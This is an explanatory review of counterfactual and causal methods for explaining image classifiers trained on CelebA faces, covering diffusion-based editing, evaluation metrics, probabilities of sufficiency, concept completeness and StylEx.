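*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie) uses the diffusion model as a filter instead. Its method, ACE, searches for an adversarial example, but before the classifier scores each candidate, ACE adds a little noise to it and uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. Faint pixel patterns tend to disappear, so the search has to find changes that survive, such as a different mouth. A second stage restores the original picture wherever the edit changed little.

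The ACE study also tested its explanations on unedited photographs. Many of the edits that turned "young" into "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's output changed as predicted. Other edits suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones. It classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks raised its confidence. These photographs are good evidence because a real frown can't contain artefacts from an image generator, but there are too few of them to show how often the effect occurs.

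In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) made DiME more than 30 times faster by estimating the clean picture in a single step. With this change alone, only 55.2% of the edits changed the smile classifier's decision. Making the classifier's influence eight times stronger raised the figure to 100% but damaged the pictures. They therefore added a mask, recalculated at every step, that confines the edit to the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest.

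The same group has since published two faster methods. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level, refines the picture repeatedly and stops as soon as the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.85. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a conflict between the classifier, which pulls the picture towards the target, and the generative model, which pulls it towards a natural appearance. When the two pulls partly oppose each other, CLEAR weakens only the part of the classifier's pull that directly opposes the generative model's. It removes half of that part when the cosine between the pulls is −0.25, and all of it at −0.5 or below.

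These techniques make better pictures but can hide part of what the classifier responds to. If a classifier reacts to a texture that no natural face has, CLEAR may suppress the change that would reveal it. The masks have a similar effect. MaskDiME selects 5% of the pixels for smiles and 10% for age, so its edits are compact partly because the researchers chose those settings. A property of the whole picture, such as the blur that affected Vlassopoulos and colleagues' classifier, could hardly appear in such an explanation.

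C-VCE, published by Oueslati and colleagues in July 2026, adds a layer to the diffusion model that estimates the picture's attributes at each step. A user can overwrite one of them, for example by changing Smiling from 0 to 1, and the model removes the noise to match the new value. A mask again protects the rest of the picture. When adding a smile, C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average than L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method, but succeeded in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE.

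### Measuring an edit

Researchers commonly judge counterfactual images by four properties:

- **Flip rate** is the share of edited pictures for which the classifier returns the desired output. Oueslati and colleagues use the term differently, for the share in which an external classifier detects the new attribute.
- **Realism** is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard network converts two sets of pictures into activations, and the FID compares the average and spread of the two sets. Lower is better.
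- **Closeness** is the distance between the original and edited pixels, or the similarity of the two faces according to a face-recognition network.
- **The number of attributes changed** is the average number of CelebA attributes that differ between the two pictures according to an oracle, a second classifier trained on CelebA labels. Using an oracle to check edits can be circular.

The table gives results on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 sharper portraits from CelebA. The results come from Jacob and colleagues and from the FiRe and CLEAR papers. The ACE figures are for the version that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

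| Method | Flip rate (smile) | FID (smile) | Attributes changed (smile) | Flip rate (age) | FID (age) | Attributes changed (age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | over 99.5% | 21.9 | 5.27 | over 99.5% | 26.8 | 5.63 |
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% | 18.7 | 2.10 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 3.21 | 1.56 | 95.0% | 5.31 | 1.53 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 1.41 | 99.6% | 4.43 | 1.82 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% | 3.02 | 1.46 |
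| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 | 100.0% | 4.11 | 1.38 |

On the ordinary, smaller CelebA pictures, MaskDiME and FiRe both flip every decision about smiling. Their FIDs are almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.69, but MaskDiME changes 2.78 attributes on average and FiRe changes 1.71.

The usual FID exaggerates the improvement in realism. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that editing leaves most of a picture's pixels unchanged, so comparing edited pictures with a set that includes their originals gives too good a score. They propose splitting the set of pictures in half, editing one half and comparing it with the other. By the usual FID, DiME's smile edits score more than five times as high as ACE's. With the split, DiME scores 27.7 and ACE 20.2.

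Changing very few attributes can also be a bad sign. ECED, another method in the CLEAR comparison, changes an average of only 0.84 attributes when it flips the age classifier's prediction, so the oracle must have detected no change, even in Young, in at least 16% of the faces. Some of those edits may be closer to adversarial examples than to visible ageing. A natural smile, by contrast, often opens the mouth and raises the cheeks, so a realistic edit may rightly change three labels. Another measure, the correlation difference, tests whether attributes change together as they do in the training data, and lower is better. On CelebA smiles, FiRe scores slightly worse than DiME (2.59 against 2.30), although it changes fewer than half as many attributes.

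None of these measures shows that the visible change caused the flip. An adversarial example would also count towards the flip rate and would score very well on closeness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no correct answers to check counterfactual explanations against.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use the example of a CelebA classifier for blond hair, a label that is correlated with Heavy Makeup, Attractive and being female. Methods that move a face straight towards the other side of the decision boundary may change hair colour and gender at once, so a viewer cannot tell which change affected the classifier's decision. Bender and colleagues instead move the picture's code along one direction at a time and turn each result back into a picture. When they rank directions by importance, they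 count a flip only if the edit also moved the intended component. This test is stricter than the flip rate, but it still depends on each direction representing a single attribute, which the makeup direction did not.

### A beard on a woman's face

Few women in CelebA have beards, so an editing method must either produce an atypical face or fail to add the beard. Oueslati and colleagues tested this edit with L-DVCE and C-VCE. An external classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of L-DVCE's pictures and 1.3% of C-VCE's. L-DVCE pasted facial hair onto the women's faces, with visible flaws. Oueslati and colleagues think C-VCE left the women without beards because bearded women are rare in the training data, and they count the result in its favour since the pictures remain plausible.

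This is a problem for someone explaining a classifier. Suppose that a beard lowers an attractiveness classifier's output for women by 0.30, and that edits without a detectable beard have no effect. With C-VCE, only 1.27% of the edits produce a detectable beard, so the average measured drop would be 0.0127 × 0.30, or about 0.004. An auditor who didn't look at the pictures would conclude that the classifier ignores beards on women, although it had been shown hardly any. The 1.3% reflects CelebA and the editing model, not the classifier under study.

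With L-DVCE, the measured drop would be 0.7483 × 0.30, or about 0.22, plus any effect of flaws in the pictures. The classifier would at least receive pictures with beards, but it might be reacting to a smeared chin or a hard edge around the hair. A beard detector can respond to a crude imitation, so the 74.8% does not rule that out. Adding a similar flaw without a beard would help separate the effect of the beard from that of the flaw.

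A third outcome is that the edit makes the whole face look more male, as some of Denton and colleagues' directions may have done. The measured effect would then combine the effect of the beard with that of the other changes. Similarly, when Oueslati and colleagues set the Male attribute in C-VCE, the model removed features such as makeup from a woman's face but kept her long hair, because CelebA includes long-haired men.

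The choice resembles the one between marginal and conditional averaging of Shapley values. Pasting the beard on shows how the classifier responds to an attribute in any combination, including rare ones, while keeping to typical faces shows how its output varies across faces like those in CelebA. Denton and colleagues consider the ability to test under-represented combinations a strength of generated pictures. An auditor worried about women with facial hair needs that test, because an analysis based on typical faces would leave those women out. As with the frown, photographing the same woman in the same light, with and without a convincing false beard, might work better than either editing method.

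## Causal explanations: when changing an attribute is enough to change the verdict

An editing network that makes a woman in a photograph look older can keep her hair brown or let it turn gray. Keeping it brown tests how the classifier responds to an older face alone. Gray hair brings the picture closer to how she would look in thirty years, but the classifier may then respond to the hair. Most counterfactual methods leave this choice to the editing network. Causal explanations base it on an explicit model of how attributes influence each other, and then report the probability that the output flips.

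### Necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the two central quantities in 1999. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2000, shows what can be learned about them from data. Let A be 1 if a face has an attribute and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the classifier returns "attractive" and 0 if not.

Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y[A=0] = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

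Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y[A=1] = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

Y[A=0] is the output a face would have received without the attribute, and Y[A=1] is the output the same face would have received with it. For necessity, the condition after the vertical bar selects faces with both the attribute and the favourable output, while for sufficiency it selects faces with neither.

Suppose that 30 of 100 faces have makeup and receive "attractive", and that removing the makeup changes the output for 6 of them. PN is then 6/30, or 0.2. Another 40 faces have no makeup and receive "unattractive", and adding makeup changes the output for 16 of them, so PS is 16/40, or 0.4. Adding makeup fairly often changes the output to "attractive", but most faces with makeup that receive "attractive" would still receive it without the makeup.

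When the attribute and the output each have only two values, the same probability can measure both sufficiency and necessity. For example, the probability that removing a big nose flips the verdict from "unattractive" to "attractive" measures both how sufficient a smaller nose is for "attractive" and how necessary the big nose is for "unattractive".

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Tian and Pearl point out that frequencies alone therefore cannot determine either probability, even if no hidden factor influences both cause and effect. A classifier is easier to study because a researcher can run it on as many versions of a face as needed. The uncertainty is in the altered pictures, because no photograph exists of the same woman at the same moment with a different attribute.

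### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl answers such questions with a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable's value from its direct causes and a background variable. Background variables stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as genes that affect hair colour, and the model assigns probabilities to their values.

Bjøru and colleagues built a model of this kind for CelebA. In it, gender and age are the direct causes of gray hair. Each has two values, so 16 rules could link them to gray hair. The researchers allowed five of these rules and gave each a share of the population that fits the dataset's labels.

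| Rule for gray hair | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.774 |
| Only if male and old | 0.151 |
| Only if old | 0.071 |
| If male or old | 0.003 |
| Always | 0.001 |

To find out whether a young man without gray hair would have it if he were old, one takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** uses the photograph to update the background. A young man who followed either of the last two rules would already be gray, so only the first three remain, with a total share of 0.996.
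2. **Action** sets his age to old and leaves his gender alone.
3. **Prediction** applies the remaining rules. Two of them now make him gray, so the probability is (0.151 + 0.071) / 0.996, or about 0.22.

The same steps give 0.07 for a young woman.

Abduction matters more for a young man who is already gray. Only the last two rules fit him, and under both he stays gray when he gets older. Without abduction, the model would pick his hair color at random, as it would for any old man, and he would lose his gray hair about three times in four. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) calls the calculation without abduction an intervention, which describes a population rather than a particular case. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) applied the three steps to neural networks that generate images. Its counterfactuals change the chosen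 mechanism but keep the background noise inferred from the observed image.

### Causal counterfactuals and edited pictures

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe a face dataset in which the older people are mostly men. An ordinary editing network asked to make a woman older may also make her look male, because age and gender are correlated in the data. It may also fail to turn her hair gray. In a causal counterfactual, her gender stays the same because age does not cause it, and her hair turns gray with the probability given by the causal model.

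Pan and Bareinboim also prove that labelled photographs almost never determine the causal counterfactual, and that adding the correct causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects) does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have gray hair. If a person's hair colour in old age is unrelated to their hair colour in youth, a young person without gray hair would have it in old age with probability 0.4. If everyone who is gray when young would also be gray when old, the probability is 0.25. Both assumptions are consistent with the same graph and fit the data perfectly.

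Tian and Pearl's formulas give the full range of possible answers. At one extreme, the 20% who are gray when young are all among the 40% who would be gray when old. Another 20% of the population would then turn gray, out of the 80% who are not gray when young, so the probability is 0.25. At the other extreme, the two groups do not overlap, so the 40% all come from the 80% and the probability is 0.5.

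Unlabelled features are even less certain. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, ageing a face always reverses whether it is smiling, yet the data look the same as if age had no effect on smiles. In their own editing method, the user therefore chooses which labelled attributes matter, and only the answers for these must stay within the possible range. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) also relies on indirect measures such as realism, because there is no correct picture to compare an edit with.

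### An early version without a graph

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, estimated necessity and sufficiency for an attractiveness classifier trained on CelebA. They used six attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. For simplicity, they assumed that none of these influences another.

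The researchers generated 200 faces with StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, and trained a small network to edit them. This network takes a face's latent code and the desired attributes and returns a new code. Training penalises the network when an attribute classifier does not detect the desired attributes in the resulting picture, and when the new code is far from the old one. The researchers ran the attractiveness classifier on each face before and after editing and counted how often its verdict changed. They scored increases and decreases in an attribute separately.

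To check the method, they replaced the attractiveness classifier with a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each attribute's value by a fixed weight and turns the sum into a probability. Its weights are known, so the method's scores should reflect them. Youth and heavy makeup had high positive weights, and increasing these attributes was most likely to flip "unattractive" to "attractive". Maleness, moustache and baldness had negative weights, and increasing them often flipped "attractive" to "unattractive".

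The check shows that the scores can recover the main pattern of a simple rule. But it is an easy test, because the regression uses only attribute values, which the editing network had learned to control. An edit that also changed the lighting or jaw shape would affect the regression only if it altered those values, but it could still affect a classifier that works from pixels.

For the real classifier, increasing makeup and youth was again the most likely way to change "unattractive" to "attractive". Decreasing maleness or baldness also scored high. The scores are shown in bar charts, and small differences between them mean little. If the classifier labeled about half of the 200 faces "unattractive", chance alone could shift a sufficiency score of 0.5 by ten percentage points in either direction.

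Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the attributes' effects. Their edits often changed other attributes too, which they present as a sign of realism. That is hard to reconcile with treating the attributes as independent, because if adding makeup also makes a face less male, the score for makeup includes part of the effect of gender. In *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, members of the same group said the next step was to use causal graphs to avoid changes caused by spurious correlations.

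### Adding a graph over the attributes

Bjøru and colleagues' system has three parts. The first is the classifier to be explained, a standard network that predicts either Young or Attractive with more than 80% accuracy. The second is a structural causal model over some of CelebA's attributes. The third is StarGAN, an image editor that alters a photograph to match a given list of attribute values.

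For one photograph, the probability of sufficiency is

PS = Σ P(s | photograph, change) × flip(s)

Here s ranges over the possible values of the attributes that the change influences, and flip(s) is 1 if the classifier's output flips for the picture edited to match s, and 0 otherwise.

One example is the woman mentioned earlier, whom the classifier still called young when the editor switched off Young without adding gray hair or glasses. In the graph, age influences both, so calculating PS also requires pictures of her with gray hair, with glasses and with both. The classifier returned "old" for all three. PS is therefore the probability that ageing would give her gray hair, glasses or both, which the model estimates as 0.121. Gray hair alone accounts for about 0.07 of this. Without the graph, the system would have made only the picture with neither, and PS would have been 0.

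The researchers also averaged the probability of sufficiency (PS) over groups of test pictures. Among people classified as young who did not have gray hair, adding gray hair changed the output to "old" with probability 0.318. The probability was 0.002 for adding glasses, 0.000 for removing makeup and 0.972 for switching off the Young attribute. For gray hair, it was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. It was also higher for people with glasses, but the 0.400 for women with glasses comes from only 15 pictures.

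Whether a verdict flips depends on how much gray hair shifts the classifier's output and on how close the face already was to the decision boundary. The gap between men and women therefore does not prove that the classifier gives gray hair more weight in men. Men in CelebA tend to be older, so the men classified as young may have started closer to "old". Comparing the average change in the classifier's probability between men and women would help separate a stronger effect from a closer starting point.

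Bjøru and colleagues considered young people whom the attractiveness classifier had labelled unattractive. The table gives each attribute change's probability of sufficiency for flipping the output to "attractive", along with its TCAV score.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Big Nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add Pointy Nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
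| Add Smiling | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Add Bushy Eyebrows | 0.177 | 0.109 | 0.182 | 0.292 |
| Add 5 o'Clock Shadow | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.251 |
| Remove Arched Eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Add Arched Eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove Bushy Eyebrows | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Add Big Nose | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.314 | 0.270 |

Removing a big nose had the strongest effect on the classifier's verdict for women, and adding a pointy nose had the strongest effect for men. These results describe only the classifier's behavior.

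### How much the graph contributes

Most of these numbers do not depend on the causal graph. Gray hair, glasses and the attributes in the table influence nothing else in the model, so changing one of them requires only one edited picture. The score of 0.318 for gray hair is the share of edited faces that the classifier called old, a flip rate like those Denton and colleagues reported.

The graph matters for attributes that influence others, such as makeup. In Bjøru and colleagues' model, makeup makes a pointy nose and arched eyebrows more likely. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had called unattractive, adding makeup scored 0.410 with the graph and 0.353 when the attributes were treated as independent. About a seventh of the effect therefore comes through other attributes. Most of this indirect effect probably comes through the nose, because the edits for a pointy nose flipped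 far more outputs than those for arched eyebrows. The graph raised the score for switching off Young only from 0.966 to 0.972.

Bjøru and colleagues also calculated intervals for PS when the graph is known but the functions are not. They allowed every possible rule, considered every assignment of shares that reproduces the frequencies in CelebA, and reported the lowest and highest resulting values.

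| Change | Chosen model | Interval | Attributes treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off Young, one woman | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| Switch off Young, all classified as young | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Add makeup, young women classified as unattractive | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The intervals are much narrower than the range of 0.25 to 0.5 in Pan and Bareinboim's example. For gray hair, this is because hardly any young people in CelebA have it. The shares given earlier imply that 0.1% of young women and 7.5% of old women have gray hair. The probability that a young woman would turn gray must therefore lie between 0.074 and 0.075, whatever rules apply.

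Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare observations, the interval can run from 0 to 1, so two models that both fit the data could give opposite explanations, each with apparent certainty. Partial knowledge can narrow the interval, for example by ruling out people who are gray-haired when young but not when old. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly shows how knowing part of a causal graph can tighten such bounds.

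The intervals cover only uncertainty about the functions, assuming that the arrows are right and the editor works as intended. All three values for independent attributes fall outside their intervals, so in these examples, removing the arrows changed the result more than choosing different functions did.

Bjøru and colleagues reported probabilities only for changing one attribute at a time, although a verdict may depend on a combination. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for combinations by erasing concepts from a network's activations. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the output when all the other concepts in the vocabulary are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. They call a set "sufficient" if it is enough to keep the present output, whereas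 Pearl's probability concerns a new value that would change the output. They tested the method on objects and satellite images. Because it relies on concept directions, applying it to faces would raise the problem of separating lipstick from femininity.

### Why TCAV and sufficiency disagree about eyebrows

The two methods differ most on arched eyebrows. For women, adding them has a TCAV score of 0.995, almost the maximum, but a sufficiency of only 0.034.

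These two figures are compatible because a TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect. If arched eyebrows raised every woman's probability from 0.20 to 0.22, the TCAV score would be 1 and the sufficiency 0.

The effect of removing arched eyebrows is harder to explain. The TCAV score of 0.011 implies that removing them should lower the classifier's attractiveness score for almost every face. Yet it flipped 8.5% of women and 21.4% of men from "unattractive" to "attractive". A small positive effect of arched eyebrows could not produce those flips. Either the TCAV direction or the edit probably involves something besides eyebrows.

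Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the direction is at fault, because TCAV is more exposed to correlated attributes. Earlier experiments make this plausible. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured the average change in a classifier's output when an attribute is switched on:

CaCE = average output with the attribute set to present − average output with it set to absent

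A classifier was trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. It learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars had no effect on its predictions. The CaCE for colour was therefore 0, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

They also trained gender classifiers on selected CelebA pictures. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blond, blond hair had a TCAV score of 0.755, while editing the hair colour with StarGAN changed the output by only 0.049 on average. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, the TCAV score was 1 and the average change was 0.523. The two measures capture different quantities on different scales, so their values are not directly comparable.

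The low score could also be due to the image editor, StarGAN. Goyal and colleagues tested a method that encodes an image and generates an altered version. They used images of bars, for which they knew the true effect of colour. The method measured an effect of 0.30 in one test where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 in another where it was 0.39. Their generative model was not StarGAN, but the results show that a flawed edit can hide most of a real effect. If StarGAN barely changed the eyebrows, we could infer little from a sufficiency of 0.034 about how the classifier treats them.

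Comparing women with similar makeup when fitting the TCAV direction would test the first possibility, and asking people what changed between the original and edited photographs would test the second.

### Testing the assumptions

Bjøru and colleagues detected statistical links between attributes in CelebA and used a language model to choose the most likely direction of each. They also set some constraints themselves, such as that age and gender do not influence each other. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models are quite good at choosing the direction of a causal link but can struggle to tell whether a correlation is causal at all. Bjøru and colleagues use the language model for the easier of these two tasks. However, a link in the data may come from how the photographs were selected, and the method can still treat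 it as causal.

For example, the arrow from makeup to a pointy nose may be causal, since contouring can make a nose look narrower. But the link could also arise because annotators tended to tick Pointy Nose for glamorous photographs, in which case makeup should not receive credit for the nose. If all of makeup's arrows were wrong, its score would fall from 0.410 to 0.353, so wrong arrows inflate it by at most 0.057. Missing arrows could make the score too low.

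The model also assumes that no hidden factor influences two attributes at once. Pan and Bareinboim call this assumption strong, and in their own example age and gender may be linked by how the dataset was collected. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) tests the choice of graph by replacing the assumed graph for CelebA with a wrong one and comparing the resulting counterfactuals. Its method keeps the causal rules intact and looks for changes in earlier causes. To give an elderly woman a beard, it might change her gender and age, but the result depends entirely on which attributes the graph treats as causes of a beard.

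*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) automates more of this work. A model that processes images and text proposes a graph of the attributes and their effects for each picture, and the system passes a change along the graph's arrows before editing the picture. The paper demonstrates this on a few images, including faces. Generating a new graph for every picture saves labour but gives experts less chance to check the arrows.

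**Gender and smiling.** One arrow in the attractiveness model runs from gender to smiling. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that gender may affect smiling indirectly, through social expectations, or that the link may come from how the photographs were selected, in which case the arrow would be wrong. A wrong arrow would not affect the published scores, because calculating them never involves changing gender, and setting Smiling directly overrides its causes. It would matter if someone asked whether the classifier would have called a woman attractive had she been a man. Changing her gender in the model would also change how likely she is to smile, and the answer would include the effect of that change on the classifier's verdict.

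**Unrequested changes in age.** StarGAN learned age from CelebA's yes-or-no Young label. Bjøru and colleagues warn that when it edits a face near the dividing line with Young left on, it may make the face look more typically young. If the classifier tends to rate younger faces as attractive, this change in age could flip the output to "attractive", although the explanation would attribute the flip to the nose. The error would go the other way for the age classifier. A younger face would make gray hair less likely to flip the output to "old", so 0.318 could be too low.

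Some of the other results limit how large this error can be. Removing bushy eyebrows from young women or men flipped no outputs to "attractive", and neither did adding a big nose to women, although the editor could have made those faces younger too. A large rejuvenating effect should have produced some flips there, unless the requested change cancelled it out. Running the editor with every attribute unchanged and counting the flips would test this directly. Goyal and colleagues proposed a similar test with a dummy attribute that should have no effect. Bjøru and colleagues checked the edits by eye and assumed that the unwanted effects were negligible for the pictures they chose.

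The score for stubble on women is more concerning. Adding a 5 o'clock shadow supposedly changed the classifier's verdict to "attractive" for 13.9% of the women. The table of results has no figure for removing stubble from women, presumably because no women in the test group had it. StarGAN would have had very few examples to learn this edit from, so some other change to the face may have caused the new verdicts.

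The editor and the classifier were also trained on the same dataset, so edits can still add lipstick along with makeup. Bjøru and colleagues therefore recommend a sufficiently large vocabulary.

Adding a pointy nose had the highest score for men, at 0.306, meaning that the classifier changed its output for 30.6% of the edited men. Something in the edits affected the classifier, but it may not have been the shape of the nose. Pointy Nose has the least consistent labels of any attribute in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, and StarGAN learned how to make this edit from those labels. The edit may narrow the nose, but it may also lighten the skin, soften the features or change whatever else led annotators to apply the label. Showing that nose shape caused the effect would require measuring the noses before and after editing, then repeating the test with an edit that changes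 only their shape.

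## What forty labels leave out

An attractiveness classifier that responds only to studio lighting might label every studio portrait "attractive" and every other photograph "unattractive." CelebA has no label for lighting, so an explanation limited to its labels could at best include attributes that correlate with studio lighting.

Suppose that 40 of 100 faces have heavy makeup, and that 32 of these 40 pictures are studio portraits, compared with 18 of the other 60. The classifier returns "attractive" for the 50 studio portraits and ignores makeup. The rule "attractive if the face has heavy makeup" still matches its output on 74 of the 100 faces. Counterfactual images would avoid this mistake if the editor changed only the makeup, since the output would stay the same. But changing any other CelebA attribute alone would not affect the output either, because none of the forty labels records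 whether a picture is a studio portrait. The test would therefore not show what the classifier uses. An editor trained on CelebA might also soften the light whenever it adds makeup, which could change the output and make the classifier seem to rely on makeup.

### How much a vocabulary can express

Completeness is the degree to which a vocabulary can express a classifier's behaviour. It differs from the condition of the same name for contribution scores, which can add up perfectly and still credit the wrong attributes. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define completeness for a set of concept directions:

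completeness = (A_attributes − A_guess) / (A_classifier − A_guess)

A_classifier is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and A_guess is the share that random guessing would get right. A_attributes is the highest share that could be reached from the attribute scores alone. To estimate it, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the attribute scores back into a full set of activations, which they feed to the rest of the classifier. A value of 1 means that the attributes preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

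For the lighting classifier's outputs, the formula gives heavy makeup a completeness of (74 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.48. Completeness measures how well attributes predict the output, whether or not the classifier uses them, so an attribute it ignores can seem to explain nearly half of its behaviour.

How often the attributes reproduce a classifier's own outputs, including its mistakes, is a better test of faithfulness than how well they predict the dataset's labels. Yeh and colleagues note that the completeness formula can describe a dataset as well as a network. Park and He's classifier, which used the other 39 labels, reached 79% accuracy on Attractive, against about 82% for networks that work from pixels. With guessing at 50%, the completeness of the 39 labels is about 0.9, which suggests that they leave out little of what is needed to predict the Attractive label. But two classifiers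 that are wrong on 21% and 18% of pictures could still disagree with each other on 3% to 39% of them.

Completeness is a property of a set of attributes, and it can't always be divided neatly among them. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a classifier returns "yes" when an odd number of attributes are present, and each attribute is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the attributes but one can only guess, so completeness is 0. Adding the last attribute raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues also warn that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still not be enough to explain the predictions.

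*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts that might be relevant if completeness is low. For the lighting classifier, this works only if someone already suspects that lighting matters.

### Reporting the remainder

A more modest response is to state how much the labels leave unexplained, as De Mijolla and colleagues do with the "unlabelled" share in their Shapley values. They treat the photograph's identity as one more attribute. They swap in another photograph from the dataset and use the editing network to give the new face the original's hair colour, age, gender and other labelled attributes. Any remaining effect on the output counts as unlabelled. For one man classified as attractive, the unlabelled share accounted for a large part of the prediction.

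For the lighting classifier, the unlabelled share would be nearly everything, which is correct but does not identify lighting. This share would also include the editing network's failures. If the network only partly transfers a hair colour, some of the effect of hair colour is counted as unlabelled.

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) splits a classifier into a labelled and an unlabelled part. It first fits a weighted sum of attribute labels to the classifier's outputs, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It then fixes these weights and adds a few unnamed directions from the classifier's activations. If it fitted both parts together, it could copy the classifier's last layer and ignore the attributes.

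The tests used scenes and birds, not faces. Six of the 112 labelled attributes were enough to reproduce 95.7% of a network's decisions between indoor and outdoor scenes. When the network had to choose among 16 kinds of scene, the labelled attributes reproduced only 46.2% of its decisions. The highest achievable figure was 78.0%, because the explanation used a different set of pictures from the one the network had learned from. Adding eight unnamed directions raised the share of decisions reproduced from 46.2% to over 75%.

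The attributes recovered 46.2% of predictions on average, but this varied widely by category. They recovered 99% of the "home or hotel" predictions and none of the predictions for seven other categories. An explanation of a face classifier could similarly work well for young women and fail for older men, so the unexplained remainder is worth reporting separately for each group.

Inspecting the pictures that most activate an unnamed direction can suggest what it represents. One direction seemed to respond to castle-like buildings. However, because Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the labels first, their method attributes to the labels the effects of anything correlated with them. In the lighting example, makeup would account for 74 of the 100 predictions, leaving a remainder of 26 when it should be 100.

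### Discovering attributes without labels

StylEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Style*, finds attributes without a vocabulary. It searches a generator's style coordinates, which are numbers that control how each layer draws the picture, for those that affect the classifier. It works as follows:

1. Train a generator, an encoder and a network that judges realism, leaving the classifier unchanged. The generator rebuilds each photograph from the encoder's code and the classifier's output.
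2. During training, penalise differences between the photograph and the rebuilt picture, including any difference in the classifier's output. This pushes the generator to preserve details that matter to the classifier, even if people would hardly notice them.
3. Take photographs that the classifier does not assign to a chosen class, such as "young". Raise and lower each style coordinate in turn, and record how the score for that class changes.
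4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. Set aside the photographs on which it had a large effect, then repeat the search on the rest.
5. Show people pictures before and after each change, and let them name what changed.

To explain the classification of a single photograph, StylEx either ranks the coordinates by how much each one affects the classifier's output or combines them one at a time until the predicted class changes.

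The researchers tested StylEx on classifiers of perceived gender and perceived age, using the FFHQ face dataset instead of CelebA. In the first user study, people watched two animations of one coordinate changing, then chose which of two more animations showed the same change. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table compares StylEx with an earlier method of selecting coordinates from a standard generator. It also shows how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's prediction.

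| Classifier | Correct picks, earlier method | Correct picks, StylEx | Flips, earlier method | Flips, StylEx trained without the classifier | Flips, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
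| Eye disease | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made a large difference for leaves and eye scans but almost none for faces. An ordinary face generator apparently already produces most of the features these two classifiers respond to, so the results on faces came mainly from the search for coordinates. Changing ten coordinates still failed to flip about one in six of the gender classifier's decisions.

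In the second study, other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true for fewer than half of the coordinates from the earlier method.

These studies show that people can recognise and name the changes, but not that the named feature changed the classifier's output, since a coordinate that adds glasses might also darken the eyebrows. For the lighting classifier, StylEx could well find a coordinate that changes the light, but viewers might call the change "smoother skin" or "makeup".

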